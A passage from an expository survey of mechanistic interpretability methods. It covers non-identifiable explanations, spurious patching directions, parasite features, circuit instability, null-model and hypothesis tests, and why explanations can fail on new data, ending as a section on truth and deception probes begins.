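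Testing on new names therefore reveals alignments that depend on memorised names. It does not guarantee a unique algorithm for a trained network, since And-Or and And-Or-And both passed the test on new vectors.

Even the flexible maps failed for some algorithms. One candidate for the equality task copies the first of the four input vectors into its variable, and its IIA stayed near 50 per cent. The map fitted more than 99 per cent of the training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them, but it could not fit the training data when there were 1.28 million. A suitable φ probably exists, in line with the theorem, but is too complicated for the reversible network to learn in full. Limiting the size of the map can therefore rule out some algorithms in practice, but the definition of causal abstraction does not specify what the limit should be.

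### Patching a direction that the network does not use

A dispute that predates the theorem concerns rotations, the most restricted maps in common use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the output as expected without using the network's normal mechanism. The swap may instead activate a dormant pathway, which can affect the output but ordinarily does not.

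A layer with three units is enough to show this. Let the input be a number x, and let

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs x, and it does so through h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0. Take a base of 1 and a source of 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. Now swap along the direction w = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two runs is (4, 0, 4), and its part along w is (2, 2, 0), so

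h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The same happens for every pair of numbers. The direction w therefore has a perfect IIA for the algorithm "store x, then output it", and so does h₃. The swap along w reads the difference from h₁, which the network ignores, and uses it to switch on h₂.

Ablating w does not reveal the problem, because it makes the network appear to need w. When x = 5, removing the part of (5, 0, 5) along w leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. But setting both h₁ and h₂ to 0 keeps the output at 5, so the network needs neither.

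Makelov and colleagues argue that researchers need more evidence than a successful patch before concluding that the network represents the feature in the patched subspace. They do not claim that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that this notion of an illusion is too broad because it also includes intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches.

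One of their arguments is that a network may write a variable along a direction that later layers only partly read. In the earlier example, the layer's two units always have the same value t. The network represents t along (1, 1), but the output depends only on the first unit. Swapping along (1, 1) turns (t_b, t_b) into (t_s, t_s), which is exactly the source's state. A rule against any direction that overlaps with a unit that doesn't affect the output would therefore reject a sound explanation.

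The swap puts the two-unit layer in a state that some input also produces, but it puts the three-unit layer in (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. Checking whether swapped activations resemble natural ones would distinguish these cases, but it would not catch every spurious direction.

### Parasite features

Both directions in a spurious alignment can be active in normal use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one added neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can link the two, so that swapping "man" for "woman" appears to change "is" to "are". They call the result a parasite feature.

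A linear map is enough. Let g be the neuron's value and n the position along the number direction, where a positive n gives a plural verb. All subjects are singular, with n = −1. Choose the coordinates

z₁ = g, z₂ = n − g

so that n = z₁ + z₂. For a masculine base, g = −1 and z₂ = 0. Swapping in z₁ = 1 from a feminine source gives n = 1, and the verb becomes plural.

A rotation is more limited. Swapping along a direction at an angle θ to the gender neuron, in the plane of g and n, moves n by 2 sin θ cos θ when g differs by 2. This is at most 1, so n can move from −1 to 0 but no further. With a larger difference in g, a rotation would succeed too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasite features exist for invertible linear maps whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

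They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found that the subject's gender strongly affected the verb's number, which no competent English speaker would expect the model to have learned. This case is harmless because nobody would propose that the model runs such an algorithm.

Their other, less obvious case is two-digit addition. One hypothesis in an interpretability benchmark is that a language model adds using a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, but swapping values in a plane found with the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted changes with high accuracy on held-out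 sums.

Several results suggest that the model does not use this plane to carry. Removing the plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The researchers could also train maps that used the same carry information to add or subtract numbers other than 10, an operation unrelated to carrying.

The layout of the plane was also suspicious. When the researchers moved activations to different points in it, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

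The evidence is not conclusive because other components may compensate for the missing plane, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. They define a parasite feature as a link between two "causally independent" directions. They give no general definition of causal independence, so deciding what counts as a parasite takes judgement.

The researchers point out that a perfectly identifiable alignment can still be parasitic. If a search admits only one kind of map and exactly one such map fits, the answer is unique, but the network may not use the feature in its normal operation.

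### Reasons to restrict the map

Linear maps at least prevent the lookup-table construction, because they cannot assign an arbitrary output to each pair of inputs. To justify allowing only linear maps, a researcher needs some reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly.

The evidence on whether networks represent variables linearly is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly non-linear way. Another group reported a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, although Nanda and colleagues have questioned this. The 2025 paper reports no known examples of causal variables with non-linear representations in pretrained large language models. That absence supports the restriction to linear maps, but less strongly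 than it seems to, because researchers who search mainly with linear maps will mainly find linear representations.

Sutter and colleagues raise the same circularity. It is hard to learn how networks encode information from causal abstraction if every analysis starts by assuming an answer. They recommend choosing the map case by case. A linear map is sensible if there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

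Researchers who train probes have faced the same choice about how much complexity to allow, because a powerful probe may learn the property itself instead of reading it from the network. Their proposals included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity. Arora and colleagues have applied the memorisation control to causal abstraction. Such controls can show that a map is too powerful, but according to Sutter and colleagues, the debate about probes never produced a principled way to choose the right complexity.

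### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

For some purposes, a researcher only needs to know whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva call this interpretive equivalence. Two models are equivalent if they share an interpretation, whether or not anyone has identified it.

In the three-bit task, the original network's hidden layer is (a AND b, c), while that of a network that computes b AND c first is (a, b AND c). The original network gives the inputs (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) the same activations, while the other network gives them different ones. The reverse is true of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). So no function, however complicated, can translate either hidden layer into the other. We can therefore establish that the networks process the inputs differently at this layer without proposing an algorithm for either.

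Layers in larger networks usually retain more information, so such a simple comparison would rarely show which algorithm a network runs. Sun and Toneva treat a network's representations, the sequence of activation spaces it passes through, as causal abstractions of its circuits. This reduces a complicated causal model to a single chain with one step per layer, which makes two networks easier to compare. Their definition requires linear maps of limited size to connect each layer's activations with the output.

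Because the method compares networks directly, researchers don't have to choose between candidate algorithms such as And-Or and And-Or-And. But it still relies on alignments, and Sun and Toneva note that the alignment between two causal models is not unique. Requiring linear maps also assumes something about how networks encode information. A positive result would show only that two networks share an interpretation, so if a researcher has misunderstood one of them, that misunderstanding will carry over to the other.

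## Unstable results and false discoveries

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They reported that 16 of the 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume) responded significantly to the photographs. They had tested each voxel separately at p < 0.001, a threshold at which chance alone should produce about eight false positives. When they applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

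Many researchers skipped this step at the time. In a later journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of the 260 relevant brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* (74 per cent) had corrected for multiple comparisons.

The salmon is an easy case because the question has one correct answer, that no voxel responded to the photographs. The false positives came from random noise, so a stricter threshold removes them, and a second scan would probably have produced different ones. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues create a similar artefact in a version of the language model BERT with random weights. They recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions in which the activations varied. Some correlations reached p < 0.05, although the network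 had learned nothing. The researchers expect a correction to remove these too. In harder cases, an explanation clearly beats chance but does no better than one from a random network.

Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability accounts for many of the field's unstable results and false discoveries. Sampling error can also cause both, but collecting more data reduces it, whereas exact ties between explanations remain.

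### Lucky fits among many candidates

Suppose a researcher checks a million candidate explanations on ten yes–no tests, and each wrong candidate has an even chance of passing each test. The probability that a wrong candidate passes all ten is 1/2¹⁰, so about

1,000,000 / 1,024 ≈ 977

candidates pass by luck. A researcher who reports the first one to pass will almost certainly be wrong, even if the list contains a unique correct explanation.

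Each further test halves the expected number of candidates that pass by luck, leaving about one after 20 tests and 0.001 after 30. Even with the 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, 151 such tests would bring the expected number below 0.01. Real candidates are harder to eliminate because many are only slightly wrong. A circuit that errs on 1 per cent of inputs has a 90 per cent chance of passing ten random tests and a 37 per cent chance of passing 100.

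More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between candidates that are exactly equivalent. In the network with two copies of the input, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output on every input when the ablated nodes are set to 0. If three of the million candidates are equivalent in this way, about 980 candidates will pass ten tests, and those three will still pass after 4,000 tests, when all the others have failed.

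According to Méloux and colleagues, when explanations are non-identifiable, the probability of finding a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of the hypothesis space. The calculation supports the link with size, but it applies equally to identifiable tasks. Non-identifiability determines how many candidates remain after those that fit by chance have been ruled out.

Correcting for a long list of candidates adds surprisingly few tests per candidate. Under the bound given earlier, estimating a single score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, took 738 tests. To guarantee the same accuracy for a million candidates at once, the researcher divides the permitted failure probability by a million, which raises the number to 3,501. The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the list and the number of tests in advance. Asiaee points out that circuit searches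 often scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as results come in, so estimates designed for a fixed sample can mislead.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They began with the score of a single edge e on a single prompt x:

S(e, x) = Y(x, corrupted value of e) − Y(x, clean value of e)

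Y measures the behaviour, for example as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". The researchers computed exact scores for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI) and on a greater-than task, in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. An edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

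This ratio describes individual prompts. Circuit searches average scores over many prompts. Averaging n independent scores divides the noise by √n, so a ratio of 1 becomes 10 with 100 prompts. Part of the variation is also real, because an edge may matter more on some prompts than on others.

But even a little remaining noise can change which edges are selected, producing a different circuit. Suppose that two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 1.02, and the circuit has room for only one. If each estimated average has an independent standard error of 0.1, the search picks the wrong edge about 44 per cent of the time.

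In the main experiment, the researchers tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit for each. They also tried new datasets from the same source. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits (shared edges as a percentage of the edges in either circuit) and the circuit error (the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's).

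| Task and model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Error, resampled prompts | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 67% | 11% | 88% | 3% |
| IOI, Llama | 39% | 66% | 86% | 15% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 34% | 69% | 76% | 22% |
| Greater-than, Llama | 42% | 21% | 74% | 24% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 33% | 21% | 51% | 18% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 100% | 8% | 100% | 6% |
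| Agreement, Llama | 66% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 69% | 75% | 77% | 74% |

The average overlap was 56 per cent with resampled prompts, 79 per cent with new datasets and 80 per cent with paraphrased prompts. The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task. Without that task, the three averages are 43, 75 and 80 per cent.

New datasets changed the circuits less than resampling the old one did, which is odd because both should produce sampling error. The errors also differed. For Llama on IOI, the error was 66 per cent with resampled prompts and 15 per cent with new datasets, so the two set-ups probably differ in more than the choice of prompts.

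Several of these circuits are too inaccurate to count as rival explanations. In a comparison of search settings for Llama Instruct on IOI, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and most gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of prompts. A six-edge circuit and a nine-edge circuit shared only one edge. Five of the settings produced different circuits with the same error and the same divergence from the model's probabilities. The selected edges may have contributed almost nothing, with the output determined by the activations patched into the rest of the model. GPT-2's agreement circuits were perfectly stable, but they seem to consist of one edge, which makes their stability less impressive.

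The circuits had more in common than their low overlaps suggest. When the researchers varied several settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2, the 330 circuits they found used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and seven edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. The circuits therefore differed mostly in which edges they included from a fairly small pool.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because noise from finite samples or from the approximation could explain some of the instability. For GPT-2, the overlaps sometimes clustered around several values. A search that switches between distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but a few borderline edges might also produce it.

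A more direct test of sampling error would be to use more prompts and see whether the circuits converge, much as Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for SAEs.

Even if a method converged on one answer, that would not show that the answer is unique. EAP-IG ranks edges by their average scores, and those averages converge as the dataset grows, so a fixed procedure will usually find one circuit even though others might be just as faithful. In the two-pathway network, a greedy search that always tests A first returns {B} every time, so its results have no variance even though the task is non-identifiable.

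### Different choices of method

According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially. Even with the same examples, analysts can choose different methods. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint from August 2026, Ajay Mahale examined what this would mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document, among other things, their general logic. Mahale tested whether competent analysts studying the same model would arrive at compatible statements of that logic.

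He used GPT-2 Small and IOI, and combined different options for seven choices:

- the objective that the search optimises;
- the ablation method;
- the way of corrupting prompts;
- the metric for evaluating the circuit;
- the threshold that determines its size;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where the model does the task (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it uses. The statements follow the Act's documentation requirements, but nobody filed them with a regulator.

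If n_c of the N analyses produce statement c, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses produce different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

F was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the analyses, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and many components. The next most common, from 28 per cent, attributed it to late layers and few components. Mahale proposes that a statement should count as fit for filing only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it, and his most lenient threshold was 80 per cent.

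Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A ten-edge circuit that lies inside a 10,000-edge one overlaps with it by only 0.1 per cent. About 18 per cent of all pairs combined these two sizes, which helps to explain why the median overlap was just 4 per cent. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only their layers, F fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The circuits found by the searches were therefore more consistent than random ones, but analysts would still often disagree about where the mechanism is.

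No single choice accounted for the disagreement. Standardising the evaluation metric helped most, but F was still 59.4 per cent. Standardising the seed lowered F by only 0.1 percentage points. Sampling error could still matter, because the analyses being compared differ in every other choice. If each combination of settings responded differently to the sample of prompts, using the same seed would not make them agree. A separate, more informative analysis of circuit size attributes 79 per cent of the variation to the combination of ablation method and prompt corruption, which leaves at most about 12 per cent for the sample of prompts.

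More data would therefore not remove most of the variation in size, but this does not make it a case of non-identifiability. Two analysts who choose different metrics or ablation methods are working on different interpretability tasks, so they could reach contradictory conclusions even if each task had a unique best circuit.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. He compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but two circuits that are often right will agree on many prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

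κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

However, the circuits' accuracy rose from 51 to 95 per cent as they got larger, and a third of the analyses produced circuits with only ten edges. Circuits that do little better than guessing will agree only by chance, whatever mechanism the full model uses. The low kappa suggests that many of the circuits failed to capture the mechanism, which is a different problem from having several equally good accounts of it. The study also covers only one model and one task, though Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M.

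*CIRCUS* (2026) proposes using such disagreement by recording how often each edge appears across different settings. Edges that nearly always appear form a core, and the rest either depend on the settings or are noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the researcher chooses, so an edge that appears in 90 per cent of circuits does not have a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the mechanism.

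### Comparing a result with random networks

Saliency maps, SAEs and flexible alignment maps can all produce convincing results on random networks, so beating chance is too weak a standard. Méloux and colleagues recommend comparing each result with null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher runs the same analysis on the real network and on B null models, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

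p = (1 + number of null results at least as good) / (B + 1)

If the real network were just another random one, its result would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 results. The probability that p ≤ 0.05 would then be at most 5 per cent. With 100 null models, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none does as well as the real network. It is 0.0495 if four do and 0.059 if five do. Twenty null models are enough to reach p < 0.05 if none does as well, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

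The null model determines what the test can show. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference. Randomising only the later layers and keeping the word embeddings tests whether those layers add anything. Randomly rotating a layer's activations can test whether individual units have special meanings, but it is no use for testing a linear probe because it usually leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged.

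### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing experiments, each with 100 null models.

In the first, they trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews. They averaged each BERT layer's activations over each sentence, and used 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the same layer of networks with random weights. At a 5 per cent threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat BERT at each layer.

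As in the SAE experiments, a random network's activations still reflect which words a sentence contains, so a probe can learn that "terrible" usually indicates a bad review. A probe's above-chance accuracy therefore does not show that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

The experiment also does not show that BERT failed to learn this. A non-significant result may only mean the test was too weak, and BERT's advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. Each probe had 768 weights, one per unit, and only 900 training sentences, so overfitting may have hidden some of the difference.

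For parts of speech, the researchers trained probes on individual words from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only these layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it comes from the word's identity (for example, "the" is almost always a determiner), and random layers preserve it. Comparing BERT with the random networks separates this information from what BERT's trained layers add.

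The third experiment examined the claim that language models learn a map of the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on the place names. They measured R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe predicts. This time, the null models had the trained word embeddings, but the layers above them were randomised.

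The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Place names contain geographical clues, such as endings common in one part of the world, and the embeddings may also reflect which words occur together in text. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model did better, and in the final layers its advantage was about 25 times the standard deviation of the null results.

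That number can be large even when the advantage is small, because it also depends on how much the random networks differ from one another. If their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.002, an advantage of 0.05 would be enough to produce it. Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

They conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. The comparison with random layers does not fully establish this, because random layers destroy some of the information in the embeddings. A trained model that only preserved an R² of 0.45 would beat the null models without adding any spatial information. The layers' R² would have to exceed that of the embeddings to show that the layers add something. None of these probing experiments tests whether the model uses the information.

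### Statistical tests for circuits

Researchers can also test a circuit against random alternatives inside the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests based on what an ideal circuit should do:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the inputs. A circuit fails if the data show that its share is outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent.
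- Independence: with the circuit removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be statistically independent of how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. To find out how much an irrelevant edge changes the score, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its edges. They correct for the number of edges tested, the step that the salmon scan omitted.

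They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Two others were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small. The last two came from small transformers: an induction circuit that continues repeated patterns, and a docstring circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

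| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence of a difference, so too little data makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

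The sufficiency test, one of two more lenient tests, compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. A circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of them, which is enough to establish at the 5 per cent significance level that it beats more than 90 per cent of random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 per cent as many edges as the full model. The docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits 30 per cent of the model's size. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

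The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing a circuit with the damage from removing random edges. Removing each of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. But the docstring circuit failed the test when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself.

Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, this test did more damage when it replaced activations on only the circuit's edges with those from a corrupted prompt than when it replaced them on every edge in the model. This may be because replacing every activation makes the model process the corrupted prompt normally, while replacing only some mixes two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against judging a circuit only by what happens when it is removed.

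Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20 per cent of those in the IOI circuit, without making either less faithful. The published circuits are therefore not minimal, and they are not the only ones with their level of faithfulness. But the smaller circuits are parts of the originals, so they may describe the same mechanism.

### Equally good explanations that pass the same tests

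A null-model test compares an explanation of the real network with explanations of networks that lack the mechanism, not with rival explanations of the real network. For example, the small network trained on XOR contained 85 perfect circuits. If none of 100 random networks contained a perfect XOR circuit, each of the 85 would have p = 1/101. The test would correctly show that the network's ability to compute XOR is not an accident of its architecture, but it would support all 85 circuits equally.

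Using more null models would lower the p-values of all these circuits without distinguishing between them. Comparing them with random circuits in the same network would not help either, because these circuits all have the same perfect score.

The independence test can detect some of this redundancy. Suppose a model has two pathways that each suffice for a task, and a researcher proposes a circuit containing only one. When that circuit is removed, the model still does the task through the other pathway, so its performance will usually track that of the full model and the circuit will fail the test. A circuit containing only the other pathway will fail for the same reason, while one containing both can pass. But the test cannot distinguish two algorithms that describe the same set of edges, because removing those edges has the same effect whichever description is correct.

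## Why explanations that fit can fail on new data

The 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network give the same outputs on all four inputs, which are the only ones that network receives. Most networks also receive inputs that nobody has tested. On those inputs, explanations that fit the tested inputs equally well can make different predictions. The two probes' predictions, for example, diverge when the units they read no longer match.

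### From equal fit to disagreement

Let μ be the distribution of queries used to choose an explanation, and ν the distribution of new queries. Méloux and colleagues treat the input distribution as part of the system under study, but here it is simpler to count each input as part of a query. As before, Z(μ) is the set of explanations that are exact under μ. These explanations agree on queries drawn from μ, but they need not agree on others.

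A method returns one member of Z(μ), and its built-in preferences, such as for small weights or few edges, determine which one. There are three possibilities for the new queries:

- If Z(μ) ⊆ Z(ν), every explanation that is exact on the old queries is exact on the new ones, so the choice doesn't matter.
- If only some members of Z(μ) belong to Z(ν), success depends on the method's preferences.
- If no member of Z(μ) belongs to Z(ν), every choice fails.

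For example, suppose a network accepts or rejects strings of brackets. One explanation is that it accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Another is that it also requires proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", so a researcher who tests only strings like these can't choose between them. The rules disagree on "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects, so at most one of them can be right about the network.

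The amount of disagreement limits how well the explanations can do. If two explanations give different yes–no answers to a share d of the new queries, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so

L_ν(e₁) + L_ν(e₂) ≥ d

and the worse one has an error of at least d/2. A researcher can measure d without knowing the right answers, which helps when those are expensive to obtain, as with deception.

Méloux and colleagues write that equally good explanations can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data, but an explanation can also transfer perfectly to new inputs without being unique. In the network with two copies of the input, the circuits {A} and {B} both reproduce the output whether X is usually 0 or usually 1. No change in the inputs will separate them, although an intervention will.

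A unique best explanation can also fail to transfer. If the researcher allows only the counting rule but the network checks nesting, the counting rule is the unique best explanation of the familiar strings but fails on new ones. Uniqueness guarantees transfer if E contains an explanation that is exact on both the old and the new queries. That explanation belongs to Z(μ), and if it is the only member, the method must return it.

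### Three causes of failure

An explanation can fail on new data because the method chose the wrong member of an equivalence class, because the network works differently there, or because the explanation was overfitted to a small sample. Each cause predicts different results:

| Cause | Fresh examples of the old kind | One explanation fitted to old and new data |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The explanation fails | May succeed |
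| Wrong member of the class | The explanation works | Succeeds, and fits the old data as well as before |
| Different mechanism | The explanation works | Fails, unless it describes both mechanisms |

The exception in the last row makes the second and third causes hard to separate. "The network uses one mechanism on familiar inputs and another on the rest" is also an explanation, and if E contains it, the researcher could have chosen it from the start. Fitting both kinds of input therefore doesn't show that the network works the same way on both. The researcher also has to intervene on both kinds and check whether the same components matter.

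### Simplified models of bracket matching

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only the main directions in which its queries and keys varied across 1,000 training sequences.

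With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sentences with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. The simplification had discarded directions that varied little in training but mattered for the unfamiliar structures. Overfitting can't explain the difference, because the test on familiar structures also used new sentences.

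*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) illustrates how this can happen. In a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

A simplified model can also generalise better than the original. Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original closely except on nesting deeper than in training, where the original was about 75 per cent accurate and the simplified model did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original generalises. The researchers also found gaps between original and simplified models when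 they trained models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages, and these gaps were larger for some kinds of prediction.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a network's behaviour on new data from its activations on familiar data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings on which the counting and nesting rules always agree. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, as the nesting rule requires, and many were in between.

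Eighteen one-layer networks instead accepted a new string if its first bracket was an opening one, although this rule would have misclassified half of the familiar negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks still have a circuit from early in training and suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, the networks use a different mechanism on new data.

However, their behaviour also fits a single rule: accept a string if the counts are equal and the first bracket opens. This rule gives the right answer on every training string, because the negative examples all have unequal counts, and on the new strings it gives the same answers as the first-symbol rule. The networks may have learned this third rule. Only evidence from inside the networks could show whether they switch mechanisms.

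To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the improperly nested strings. Of all the networks that rejected most of these strings, 32 per cent had no such head.

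They also measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. On networks held out at random, the head test scored 0.85, but a predictor that used only the network's size and training settings scored 0.95. On combinations of depth and weight decay that this predictor had not seen, its score fell to 0.54 and the head test's to 0.73. Inspecting a network's internals was therefore most useful when there was no record of similar networks.

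The researchers repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Of the 59 networks with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, 76 per cent followed the second rule, and 85 per cent of all the networks that followed that rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 67 per cent of the 79 networks followed the second rule, so the head improved on the base rate only modestly.

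The effects of interventions on familiar data poorly predicted their effects on new data. When the researchers made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all positions, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but accuracy on new strings often changed a lot. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Adding interventions to μ can rule out many explanations, but if every intervention uses familiar inputs, the explanations that fail on new inputs may remain.

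Causal evidence has also helped with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct in tasks such as symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. One method checked whether the key variables of a causal mechanism were realised in the model, and the other used the values of those variables to predict correctness. Both worked well on familiar data and did better on new data than methods that ignored causal roles. These results are compatible with those for bracket networks because Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule each network had learned, and an attention head can indicate which rule a network learned without carrying out that rule.

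Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who used attention patterns to predict a specific way a model could fail, then confirmed it by constructing a "visual illusion" for the model. Predictions like this are strong evidence because researchers commit to them before seeing the result.

### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers want to use probes to detect when a language model says something false, including in situations they couldn't anticipate. Several studies from 2026 tested how well such probes transfer.

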